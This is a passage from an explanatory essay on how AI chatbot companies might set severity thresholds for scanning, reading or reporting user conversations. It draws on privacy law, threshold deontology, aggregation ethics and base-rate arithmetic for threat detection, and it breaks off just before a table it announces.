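# Severity thresholds: when safety measures may override privacy and other protections

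## What a severity threshold decides and what it can override

A severity threshold is the level of harm at which an organisation may, or must, take a step that some rule otherwise forbids. Psychotherapists have long worked with one. They keep patients' secrets, but in California they may disclose them to prevent a serious and imminent threat to another person. Companies that run AI chatbots now face a similar decision. They store what users type, including much that users would tell few other people, and have to decide how serious a possible harm must be before software searches a conversation, an employee reads it or the police receive a copy.

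Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, described how Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, reported a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suspended an account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, compared the two cases to ask what a company would have to establish before it could rightly go to the police.

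### The protections at stake

A protection is a right or rule that normally blocks safety measures. Privacy, the broadest protection, is a person's interest in deciding who learns what about them. It gives people room to think aloud, confess and change their minds without an audience. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting where the person shared it. Cheon and colleagues apply this theory to chatbots. They describe any flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the condition under which it moves, and ask for a fresh justification whenever one of those changes. On this view, a company may not pass on a conversation merely because it is already on the company's server. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) add a reason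 for particular care: the humanlike features of chatbots may invite people to disclose more than they otherwise would.

Confidentiality is narrower. It is a duty on someone, such as a doctor, who is told a secret within a particular relationship, and it exists so that people who need help will ask for it. AI companies have no such professional duty, although users tell them many of the same things.

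Data protection law limits what personal data organisations may collect and for what purpose, how long they may keep it and with whom they may share it. This restricts the power organisations gain from holding files on people, even if nothing secret is ever revealed. Sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, has extra legal protection because its exposure or misuse can lead to discrimination that the person cannot easily undo.

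### The ladder of intrusive measures

An intrusive measure is a safety step that overrides a protection such as privacy. The measures available to an AI company range roughly from slightly to deeply intrusive.

| Measure | Who gains access | What changes for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning | Software | The company uses the conversation to look for danger as well as to answer |
| Keeping logs | Anyone who may later open the store | The words outlast the exchange |
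| Human reading | Company staff or contractors | A stranger learns what the user wrote and forms a judgement |
| Warning a relative or chosen contact | Someone in the user's own life | Knowledge of the problem leaves the company |
| Disclosure to the police | The state | The conversation can lead to a search, an arrest or a prosecution |

Surveillance law has a counterpart to this ladder. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception, in which intelligence services collect large quantities of communications and then search them. The European Court of Human Rights treated interception as a gradual process that interferes more with private life as it advances. *Not So Grand* (2021), a commentary on the judgment, lists the stages as retention, the application of search terms, examination by analysts, and later use or sharing. Cheon and colleagues describe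 a similar sequence for chatbots and extend it beyond the police to prosecutors. They want a separate justification for using a conversation in court, because its purpose has then shifted from preventing harm to punishing the user.

Whether scanning belongs on the ladder at all is disputed. The British government argued before the court that no meaningful interference occurred until the system selected communications for examination. *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, an article on the American constitutional rule against unreasonable searches, likewise concludes that people whose information reaches only automated systems suffer no loss of privacy that the law should recognise. Chopra and White disagree in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, arguing that what the machine is able and empowered to do matters, even if no human had access. The Open Rights Group,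 a campaign organisation, adds in *Automate and chill* that European data protection law does not distinguish between machine and human access. Chopra and White's argument is the stronger one for a safety scanner, because its whole function is to send conversations to a reviewer, whereas a spam filter can only move messages to a folder. A user who knows about the reviewer also has reason to write differently.

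The place of logging in the sequence is also debatable. The court puts retention first, but a chatbot provider can scan a message while answering it and then discard it. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after answering. Keeping a log is therefore a separate decision. It affects the user little at first, but it makes every more intrusive step possible a week later.

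Consent can make a measure much milder. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name another adult as a contact, who has to accept the role. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small trained team then reviews the situation. Any notice gives only the general reason for concern, without chat details or transcripts. This is much milder than a company phoning a relative the user never chose. If the user's family is the source of the danger, such a call might do more damage than a call to the police, so the ranking of the more severe measures is only a rule of thumb.

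Auditing an AI system for bias is one measure that falls outside the severity ladder, because it isn't triggered by anything a person has written or done. To find out whether a system treats ethnic or religious groups differently, an auditor usually needs to know or infer which people belong to which group. The audit therefore uses the data that the law protects most strictly, and the people concerned aren't suspected of anything. The case for it has to rest on the harm that undetected bias does to a whole group, and on how well the auditor confines the data to that use.

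### What a threshold has to fix

Companies and lawmakers often express the threshold with the word "serious", which covers only the size of the harm. A threshold can also specify how probable and imminent the harm must be, whether there must be an identifiable target, how strong the evidence must be and who decides.

A threshold based only on the size of the threatened harm would give top priority to some threats that are very unlikely to be carried out. O'Toole's *The School Shooter*, a guide to assessing threats that the FBI published after the Columbine school massacre of 1999, gives the example of a pupil who writes that he will detonate hundreds of pounds of plutonium in the school auditorium at lunchtime the next day. The threat is specific and the harm would be enormous, but O'Toole considers it plainly unlikely to come true, because no pupil is likely to have the plutonium or the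 equipment to set it off.

Strength of evidence is how good the grounds are for an estimate of probability. A reviewer might estimate the same low chance of violence for a one-line threat from a new account and for a similar line after months of conversation, but would have far more evidence for the second estimate. O'Toole gives most weight to specific and plausible details: the victim, the reason, the weapon, the time and place, and any preparations. Exclamation marks and melodrama count for little, because researchers had established no correlation between the emotional intensity of a threat and the risk that its author would act. These cues are informed professional judgement, based on FBI casework and a review of eighteen school shootings. They are weaker evidence than a validated test, and O'Toole asked for more empirical research on them.

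Imminence is how soon the harm is likely to happen. It matters to the legal idea of necessity, which requires that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as well. If the danger is a month away, there is time to try gentler measures that would be too slow for a danger tonight. An identifiable target, whether a person, a place or a group, gives the police someone or something to protect and makes it less likely that the company is acting on speculation.

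Cheon and colleagues rank these elements by comparing three sets of American rules on disclosure to prevent harm, which cover health records, stored electronic communications and psychotherapy in California. All three require serious harm and a judgement with some basis in fact or good faith, so Cheon and colleagues treat both as indispensable. They treat an identifiable target as a presumption with narrow exceptions, because only the Californian rules require one. Imminence appears in some form in all three sets of rules, but they make it a presumption too, because a strict rule would exclude a user who describes buying a gun for an attack but has not picked a date. They acknowledge that this departure from their method is a moral choice. They also insist that a human review every case before it goes to the police, to check for automated error and to ensure that a person is responsible for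 the decision.

In existing company policies, the word "serious" can leave both the kind of harm and its timing open. Anthropic's privacy policy, as Cheon and colleagues quote it, allows disclosure on a good-faith belief that it is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". A large theft next year and a shooting tonight could both fit. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), which governs requests from the state, permits disclosure without legal process on a good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. This wording specifies the kind of harm, and "emergency" partly specifies its timing. For reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", after review by trained staff. This test states the timing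 and the decision-maker explicitly, but "credible" has to cover both the probability of harm and the evidence for it.

### Measures for everyone and measures against one person

A system-wide threshold applies when a company decides whether to scan every conversation, before it knows anything about a particular user. The company has to weigh the harm that may arise among all its users, the chance that scanning will find it, and the loss to the great majority who pose no danger. An individual threshold applies later, when the company decides whether to read, warn or report, and depends on facts about one person.

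Reasons that justify a system-wide decision to look for threats can be useless for judging an individual user. According to the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Threat Assessment and Threat Management (TATM)* (2023), a guide from three American security agencies, attackers communicate their intent to a third party in 60 to 90 percent of targeted attacks. If some of them confide in a chatbot in the same way, that is a reason to look for such messages, but it doesn't show that a given user who writes something violent will attack. The figure covers only people who attacked, and many more people talk about violence and never attack. O'Toole takes it as a basic principle that most people who make threats are unlikely to carry them out.

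The European Court of Human Rights reflects this difference in its test. It expects reasonable suspicion of an individual when the state intercepts one suspect's messages, but considers this less relevant to bulk interception, which is mainly preventive. For bulk interception, the court instead required an independent body to authorise the operation at the outset, with supervision and review afterwards. It also required a fresh assessment at every stage of whether the measure is necessary and whether it is proportionate, meaning that its harm to the right does not outweigh its benefit. Before analysts search for an identifiable person, for instance by email address, they must justify and record each such search term and obtain internal approval. The judgment binds states, not chatbot companies, but its reasoning applies to any system that scans everyone and then singles out individuals. Permission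 to scan does not include permission to read an individual's data or report that person. The bias audit needs to meet only the system-wide threshold, as long as nobody uses its results against the people in the data.

Both kinds of threshold produce errors. A false alarm occurs when the company uses a measure although no harm was coming. A missed case occurs when the company does not use the measure and the harm occurs. These terms apply to each measure separately. If software flags a novelist's draft and a reviewer dismisses it, the human review was a false alarm, but there was no false alarm for disclosure to the police. Tumbler Ridge was a missed case for disclosure to the police, though the company had detected the conversations and suspended the account.

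Raising a threshold generally reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. The size of this tradeoff depends on the base rate, the share of all users or conversations that involve a real prospect of the harm. For mass violence, that share is tiny. Missed cases are also easier to recognize than false alarms, because they end in a crime that investigators can trace back. When the police visit a user and no attack follows, often nobody can tell whether the visit prevented one or the user never intended one.

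### One message on the ladder

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm going to shoot everyone at the depot. They'll be sorry they fired me."

The company decided in advance to scan everyone's messages, so scanning requires no finding about this user. The software flags the message. Keeping this conversation longer than others requires only that the possible harm be large enough, and a shooting clearly qualifies. For a human to read it, there should also be some probability that the words concern real life. If the preceding messages outline a thriller, good software may clear the flag by itself. Often it cannot, and OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance.

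The reviewer now looks for evidence in the surrounding conversation. Suppose the user lost the job that morning, rages for ten minutes, mentions no weapon or plan, and ends by asking how to claim unemployment benefit. This would fall near the low end of O'Toole's scheme, since the threat lacks detail and a person's motive may fade once they have absorbed the setback. Cheon and colleagues reach the same result for angry venting without means, timing or preparation, which in their view calls for no police report and at most a pointer to counselling.

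To warn a relative or friend, the reviewer would need more: evidence that the user may really act, a contact who could plausibly calm the situation, and enough time for that to work. OpenAI's chosen-contact feature, which deals only with self-harm, would not cover the message. If the user also mentioned a plan to die afterwards, Cheon and colleagues would assess the two risks separately. They would send the suicide risk to crisis support and test the risk to the co-workers against the conditions for disclosure to the police.

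Suppose the user now writes that there is a loaded rifle in the car and that the morning shift starts at six. The threat has a target, a means and a time, and the harm is hours away. This matches O'Toole's high level, a direct, specific and plausible threat with signs of preparation. In her view, such a threat almost always requires immediate police intervention. A reviewer must still judge whether the statements are credible in context. If they are, Cheon and colleagues would have the company pass on the threat and the details needed to identify the user, but not the rest of the conversation.

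In the hardest version, the user mentions the rifle and says it is for an attack, but gives no depot or date. Cheon and colleagues would permit a report under a narrow exception, provided that a person confirms both the intent and a realistic possibility of carrying it out, and that the company has published the exception beforehand. Under this exception, concrete preparations make up for the missing target and time. OpenAI's criteria are looser, since they allow for users who do not explicitly discuss the target, the means or the timing. If all three are unstated, the decision depends on the reviewer's estimate of how likely the user is to act.

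## Moral reasons for having a threshold at all

A reviewer who considers calling the police about the depot message has already assumed that a user's privacy gives way at some level of danger. Absolutists would object because they hold that certain duties bind whatever the consequences. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would object because they would break a confidence whenever doing so did more good than harm, however small the difference. Threshold deontology is the position between them. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome. The threshold version adds that the prohibition gives way once the consequences of obeying it become terrible enough.

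### Rights that hold until enough is at stake

Michael Moore (1989), in *Torture and the Balance of Evils*, applied this view to the interrogation of terrorist suspects by Israel's General Security Service, which a government commission had largely defended. He argues that nobody may torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but that the same act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if enough people are at risk. Moore compares the prohibition to a dam, an image he credits to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Water can rise behind the dam, but none spills over until it reaches the top. Moore sets the threshold very high. He thinks almost every decision an interrogator faces falls below it, so in practice the ban on torturing the innocent is effectively absolute.

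Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a reason why rights should not yield to ordinary gains. A person may sensibly accept one pain to avoid a worse one, because the same person gets the benefit. When a society imposes a loss on one member for the sake of others, it uses that person to benefit other people, and no larger social being gains. Nozick concludes that rights are side constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even the goal of reducing the number of rights violations. In a footnote, he leaves open whether these constraints might yield to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* faults him for never explaining why, short of such horror, rights should always override considerations of well-being.

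Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps. In a late statement quoted in Möller's *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality* (2017), he said that governments constantly trade some people's interests against others', but that certain interests matter so much that it would be wrong to sacrifice them just to secure an overall benefit. He did not believe that a right wins every time, although the word "trumps" suggests it. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he accepted that a state may override a right to protect a competing right, or to spare society a burden far greater than the one it took on by granting the right. He rejected a general right of society to whatever benefits it, because that would wipe out all other rights. Möller would stop calling rights trumps, since courts now balance most rights, including the right to private life, against competing interests.

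The case against both extremes also applies to confidentiality. If a doctor could tell an employer about a patient's depression whenever the employer stood to gain slightly more than the patient lost, patients could not rely on confidentiality. A doctor who kept quiet while a patient set off to kill a named person would be putting the patient's secret ahead of that person's life.

A right still has moral force after the threshold is crossed. In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, a master's thesis defending moderate deontology, Cook (2017) holds that overriding the right remains wrong in one respect even when it is right on balance, so whoever does it owes the victim an apology or amends. If an organisation had good reason to read someone's messages and the person turned out to be harmless, it would therefore still owe that person at least an explanation.

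### Alexander's objection

Larry Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, argues that no particular threshold can be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), which he wrote with Moore, illustrates the problem: if torturing an innocent person becomes justified when it saves a thousand lives, why is the threshold not nine hundred, or two thousand? Anthony Ellis made a similar argument in 1992, using the example of terrorists who will blow up a plane carrying 400 people unless someone commits a murder. In a series of such cases, the murder would save one person, then two, and so on up to 400. A threshold deontologist has to hold that murder changes from wrong to right somewhere in this series. Ellis sees no way to find the place, because the wrongness of murder and the badness of deaths have no common scale.

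Alexander also tries to show that any threshold leads to absurd results in cases close to it. Cook describes three of Alexander's cases, which all assume that the threshold for torturing an innocent person is exactly 100 lives at stake.

In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs, and the police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where a single hostage is. Only 99 people are now in danger, which is below the threshold, so the police have to stop, and they seem to have tortured a woman to save one person. In another, there are only 99 hostages, and the police lure a man in a wheelchair towards the bomb to bring the number to 100. The man may even benefit, because he risked injury from the blast where he was, and now the torture can begin and everyone will live. In the last case, the police torture the terrorist's brother and sister together. The threshold allows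 them to torture one person but not two, and it is unclear which of the siblings they have wronged.

Cook answers that the torture in the hostage case aims at saving all 100, so it is justified from start to finish. Luring the man is separately wrong because it uses one person as a means to using another. The answer about luring is convincing, but the one about the hostages has an awkward consequence, which Cook accepts. If the terrorist falls silent after fifty hostages, the torture was never permissible, although nobody could have known that when it began. People can apply such a threshold only afterwards, so it is little help to someone who has to decide now.

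A similar problem to the luring case can arise in ordinary investigations. If an investigator may open a suspect's letters only when ten people are in danger, and can count only nine, the investigator has a motive to find a tenth. A generous estimate would be enough to reach the threshold, without pushing a bystander towards a bomb.

### Sliding scales, blurred edges and conventional lines

One reply is that the threshold rises with the wrongness of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a sliding scale and illustrates it with the difference between stepping on a snail and stepping on a baby. Moore was writing about torture. Reading a stranger's letters is a much smaller wrong, so saving one life may be enough to justify it, even when no catastrophe is at stake. The scale also explains why a more intrusive measure should require a graver danger. But it does not determine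 where each threshold should be, so Alexander's question arises again for each one.

A sliding scale can also be accused of being consequentialism under another name. The economist Amartya Sen argued that such a view compares two sets of consequences, one of which includes the badness of breaking the rule. Moore replies that threshold deontologists do not treat their own wrongdoing as just another bad result that preventing similar acts by others could outweigh. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), he also argues that the threshold is not foreign to the theory, since the more stringent obligation prevails on both sides of it. This explains why there should be a threshold but doesn't establish where it lies.

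Another reply is that the threshold need not be an exact point, just as some men are plainly bald even though nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald. Cook proposes a range, so that in Ellis's series the murder might be forbidden before Act 50, optional from Act 50 to Act 100 and required after that. A range suits a severity threshold, which can either permit a measure or require it, but it leaves two boundaries to explain instead of one. Cook would locate them by averaging people's considered judgements, culture by culture. Alexander responds that even if almost everyone settled on 56 lives, he would want a deeper explanation of why that intuition should decide the matter. He is right that a survey can only show where people would draw the line, but it could still rule out lines that almost nobody would defend.

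The most useful reply an institution can give to the objection that a severity threshold is arbitrary is to treat the threshold as a convention. No moral change happens on a person's eighteenth birthday, but a country needs some voting age, and it can defend choosing eighteen over eight or thirty even if it can't defend choosing it over seventeen. A severity threshold can be arbitrary in the same limited way, within a range that the reasons support. The institution then has to accept some odd results in cases close to the line. This defence works only if having a line does better than judging each case on its merits, which needs a separate argument.

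### Small losses to millions and the death of one

Any threshold also depends on which losses are counted. Monitoring everyone's messages takes a little privacy from each of millions of people and may prevent a few deaths. Full aggregation adds up all the losses, so enough small ones outweigh a life. The philosopher John Taurek denied that harms to different people add up at all, because nobody suffers the total. The Stanford entry explains that few deontologists follow him, because his view implies that five deaths are no worse than one.

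Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), considers a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. She argues that the sore throat should not determine who is saved. Both philosophers allow numbers to matter when the harms are comparably serious.

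Alex Voorhoeve turned this idea into a procedure in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). His relevance view adds up only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. To test a smaller claim, he asks whether its holder could permissibly avoid that loss instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. Most people would say that nobody has to give up both legs to save a stranger's life, but that it would be wrong to refuse to put up with a headache. The loss of both legs therefore counts against a death, but no number of headaches does.

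An invented example shows how much these views differ. Suppose a messaging service has 50 million users, and scanning all their messages would prevent one murder, whose victim would lose 10 million units of well-being. Each user loses 1 unit from the scanning, or 50 million in total. Staff read the messages of 20,000 harmless people, who lose 200 units each, or 4 million. Twenty innocent people spend months in jail and lose 100,000 units each, or 2 million. The losses from scanning add up to 56 million units.

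| View | What counts against scanning | Verdict if it prevents one murder |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 56 million units, the sum of all losses | Do not scan; it would have to prevent six murders |
| Voorhoeve's relevance view | 2 million units, the months in jail | Scan |
| Comparing one person's loss with another's | 100,000 units, the largest single loss | Scan |

On the relevance view, the losses of scanned users and of those whose messages staff read don't count, because none of these people could decently refuse such a loss if a stranger's life depended on it. Months in jail do count, so if 120 innocent people were jailed instead of twenty, their losses would reach 12 million units and the verdict would turn against scanning. A strict comparison of individuals would still favour scanning.

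Unlike full aggregation, Voorhoeve's view gives a principled reason for having a severity threshold. If scanning prevented only thefts of small sums, each user's loss of privacy would be serious enough to count against the victims' losses, and 50 million such losses of privacy would probably outweigh the thefts. If scanning prevented murders, the losses of privacy would be too minor by comparison to count. On full aggregation, preventing enough petty thefts could justify the same intrusion as preventing a murder.

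Limits on aggregation also have odd results. Samantha Brennan, whose account of rights Cook discusses, holds that a right may be infringed only if at least one beneficiary has as much at stake as the person whose right it is. Cook objects that this would forbid removing one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs, yet if one more person stood to lose an arm, all the thumbs could suddenly count. Brennan also holds that no number of minor headaches could count in favour of a murder. Cook agrees that they could not justify it but thinks they must count for something. The Stanford entry calls the significance of numbers an unsolved problem for deontology.

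Restrictive views also lead to different conclusions before and after a specific threat appears. Before the scanning starts, nobody knows who the murder victim would be. If the risk is spread evenly over the 50 million users, each gains an expected 0.2 units from protection and loses an expected 1.12, so each has reason to object. Once a threat names a depot with 500 workers, one of whom is likely to die, each worker's expected loss is 20,000 units. This gives an identifiable target moral weight beyond its use as evidence, and makes acting on a specific threat easier to justify than searching everyone for threats.

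The figure of one unit may also be too low. Nozick's objection is only to adding up losses across different people, so one person's small losses over years of monitoring can still be added together. If monitoring deters some people in despair from asking for help, a few of them may suffer losses grave enough to count under any of these views.

### Who has to bear the intrusion

The example treats all innocent losses alike and leaves out the person who made the threat. The ethics of self-defence treats attackers and bystanders differently. Someone who faces a knife attack may injure the attacker, but may not injure a bystander equally badly to escape. Philosophers say that the attacker is liable to the harm, meaning that the attacker has lost, through their own conduct, the right not to suffer what is needed to stop them. A proportionate defence therefore does not wrong them.

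Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), held that a person is liable if they will violate the victim's rights unless stopped, even if they are not to blame. Jeff McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), required moral responsibility for the unjust threat. On Thomson's view, a man who is about to attack his neighbour during a psychotic episode is liable to whatever is needed to stop him. If he bears no responsibility for what he does, McMahan's view implies that he is not liable and that stopping him needs some other justification.

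Moore's article connects liability to the sliding scale. He notes that the law can treat a killing as less wrong because of the victim's guilt. Under the American felony-murder rule, a death during a serious crime can count as murder, but courts commonly refuse to apply the rule if the person killed was one of the criminals. If a person's guilt makes harming them less wrong, it also lowers the threshold for harming them. Moore considers extending this to people who threaten nobody but refuse to help, such as a terrorist's spouse who knows about the plot. The extension would not cover her if she had a good reason for her silence, such as a death threat.

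A person who sends a threat, even an empty one, has given others reason to be afraid and has little reason to complain if somebody checks whether it is serious. The check is a modest burden that the sender made necessary. A novelist whose draft happens to resemble a threat has not threatened anyone, so this justification does not apply. Liability also covers only the harm needed to avert the danger, so someone may be liable to have one message read but not to have years of correspondence handed to a prosecutor.

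Kevin Macnish's *Just Surveillance?* (2014) adapts principles from the ethics of war to surveillance. Soldiers need a just cause and proper authority, and they must discriminate between combatants and civilians. Macnish sets similar requirements for those who conduct surveillance, including that they distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else.

Scanning everyone seems to fail that requirement, since its purpose is to find out who the legitimate targets are. Its defenders have to argue that scanning is the lesser evil, because they cannot claim that most of the people scanned are liable. This is a threshold argument, and it is harder to make than an argument from liability because it asks people to accept a burden for a danger they did nothing to create. The argument is stronger if the burden is slight and falls on everyone equally, as it does when airport staff search every passenger.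 The innocent majority can also demand safeguards that a person who made a threat could not, such as the prompt deletion of any material that proves harmless.

### Fixed rules and case-by-case weighing

An organisation that accepts a threshold can write it down as a rule or let its staff weigh each case. An advantage of a rule is that people can predict what will lead to disclosure and decide what to confide. They learn almost nothing from a promise to respect privacy "unless the circumstances warrant otherwise".

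A second reason is distrust of whoever does the weighing. Even an honest organisation may overestimate the danger because it fears blame for a death, or underestimate it because it fears losing customers. In Raz's view, a rule both adds a reason and excludes some reasons that would otherwise count. A rule against disclosure below a certain level of danger can therefore exclude the organisation's worry about its reputation.

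Courts that balance rights against other interests are open to a related criticism. Many of them use a test called proportionality. The legal theorist Spector defends it against the charge that it ignores rights, but argues that it allows arbitrary decisions because judges end up relying on intuition. Möller sees balancing as moral argument, in which giving too little weight to a person's interests means failing to treat that person's life as equally important. The two positions are compatible, because balancing may be the right way to think about a conflict and still be risky to entrust to someone with a stake in the result.

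Another reason to set a rule is that people who judge cases one at a time miss how the risks add up. Suppose each report to the police carries a 5 percent chance of exposing a harmless person, and the reviewer finds that acceptable every time. After 100 independent reports, the chance that at least one harmless person has been exposed is above 99 percent. Whoever sets a policy for all the reports has to decide whether that near-certainty is acceptable, a question that never comes up for a reviewer looking at one file.

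One argument against rules is that they can fail in situations nobody foresaw when writing them. A rule that required a named target and a date, for example, would miss the user in the hardest version of the depot message. Published rules also help people who want to evade them. The deeper objection, which the Stanford entry makes against consequentialists who defend rules by their good effects, is that following a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good is irrational rule-worship. The natural reply is that decision-makers often think this is plain when it isn't. That reply is good when the decision-maker is a hurried reviewer whose employer has an interest in the outcome, but weaker when it is an independent judge with time and evidence.

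Some systems combine a strict rule with a narrow excuse. In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to use physical force in interrogations. An interrogator who used force in an emergency might still plead necessity if prosecuted, but the state could not rely on that defence to authorise force in advance. This allows for extreme cases while requiring people who claim to have faced one to justify their actions afterwards. The same approach would work less well for confidentiality, because credible threats to life are more common than ticking-bomb emergencies, and an employee who risked prosecution for every report might stay silent when someone was about to die. A published rule can instead state the minimum conditions for disclosure and let a reviewer judge whether the facts meet them.

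## How the cost of errors and the rarity of attacks fix the threshold

A published rule for disclosure has to specify how likely the harm must be, which a word such as "credible" does not do. Doctors face the same problem when a patient may or may not have a disease and the treatment carries risks. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a solution by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, which is to treat once the disease is likely enough that the expected benefit of treatment exceeds its expected harm.

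### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a threat is real. Acting on a real threat saves B, and acting on a false one costs C. The expected gain from acting is p × B, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. The gain is larger when

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that reporting a real attacker does 1,000 units of good and reporting a harmless person does 1 unit of harm. The threshold for reporting someone is then a 1 in 1,001 chance that they are an attacker, or about 0.1 percent. A company following this rule would report people who were 99.8 percent likely to be harmless. Anyone who accepts the two numbers accepts that one prevented attack is worth a thousand false reports, though many people would find the resulting policy outrageous.

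| B, if C is 1 | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

When B is much larger than C, a harm ten times as severe lowers the probability threshold to about a tenth of what it was. A more intrusive measure raises C, and so raises the threshold. If a false report sends armed police to someone's door and does 100 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for the same attack rises from 0.1 to 9.1 percent.

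B is the harm that acting averts, which is usually less than the harm threatened. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which an undetected disease does 95 units of harm and a detected and treated one still does 15, because treatment has its own burden and sometimes fails. B is therefore 80. Treating a healthy person does 5 units of harm, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6 percent. If the police can stop only half the attacks that a company reports to them, B is half as large and the probability needed roughly doubles.

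### Why most flags are false

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. A detector catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only about 0.09 percent of the flagged users are planners, just under the 0.1 percent threshold. If reporting a planner prevents 1,000 units of harm and reporting an innocent person causes one, reporting everyone flagged would prevent 9,000 units of harm and cause about 10,000.

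This detector would look superb in a product brochure. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 90 percent. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases it leaves alone, is 99.99 percent. But neither figure is the probability that a flagged user is dangerous, which also depends on the base rate. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, sets out the relation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If s is the sensitivity, q the share of harmless people flagged and π the base rate, then

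share of flags that are real = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a planner by s/q, here 9,000, which raises them from about one in 10 million to only about nine in 10,000. The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the tiny false-alarm rate for the chance that a flagged person is innocent. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only nine of the 100 million people.

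Requiring several warning signs does not necessarily prevent false alarms. Pollanen imagines a system that tracks 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion. But any 15 of the 1,000 are enough, so in a city of a million innocent people the system would flag about 226.

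False alerts also fall unevenly. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each, but residents of one are four times as likely to match any given attribute because the authorities watch it more closely. With 100 attributes and a threshold of three matches, the less watched neighbourhood has about 1,400 false alerts and the more watched one about 32,300. Pollanen derived these figures mathematically and has not tested them on an operating surveillance system. They assume that the system counts matches without adjusting for how much data it holds on each person. A chatbot company that counted alarming phrases this way over a user's whole history would produce more false alerts for its heaviest users.

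### What a human review adds

Suppose staff read all the flagged conversations before anyone calls the police, and they keep eight of the nine real cases and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. The share of real cases rises from 0.09 percent, which is too low to justify a police report, to 7.4 percent, which is far above the 0.1 percent threshold. Reporting the remaining 108 cases would prevent 8,000 units of harm and cause 100.

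The review itself also does harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* quotes a former reviewer who felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living". If each harmless user loses 0.1 units when a stranger reads their conversation, the review does 1,000 units of harm in total, and the scheme still has a net benefit of 6,900. The net benefit would fall to zero if each reading did 0.79 units of harm, nearly as much as a false report does.

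Scanning also burdens users. If each of the 100 million users lost 0.0001 units, the losses would add up to 10,000 units and cancel the entire gain. On Voorhoeve's relevance view, though, losses that small would not count against saving a life.

Reading has a separate threshold from reporting. Reviewing a real planner has an eight-in-nine chance of leading to a report that prevents 1,000 units of harm, so it prevents about 889 units on average. Reviewing a harmless user does 0.1 units of harm and carries a one percent chance of a false report, for an expected total of 0.11. Reading is therefore justified when the chance that a user is a real planner exceeds about 0.012 percent, and among the raw flags that chance is about seven times higher.

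These results depend on a very good reviewer, who dismisses 99 percent of the false cases and only one real case in nine. The reviewer would meet a real planner about once in every 1,100 files. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites a long line of research in which people watching for a signal detect it less reliably as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on. People also check less when the automated system they supervise rarely fails. A second look helps only if it adds evidence that the detector did not already use well. A reviewer who sees one alarming sentence out of context will tend to make the same mistakes as the detector.

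If each false report did 100 units of harm, reporting the 108 reviewed cases would prevent 8,000 units of harm and cause 10,000, so even the reviewed flags would not justify calling the police. The company would need a stricter review or a gentler response.

### Choosing the cut-off

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off at which the software raises a flag. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of harmless cases flagged for every possible cut-off, showing the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Changing the cut-off selects a different point on the same curve, and getting a better curve requires a better detector.

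The figures below extend the example to other cut-offs, with B at 1,000, C at 1 and no human review.

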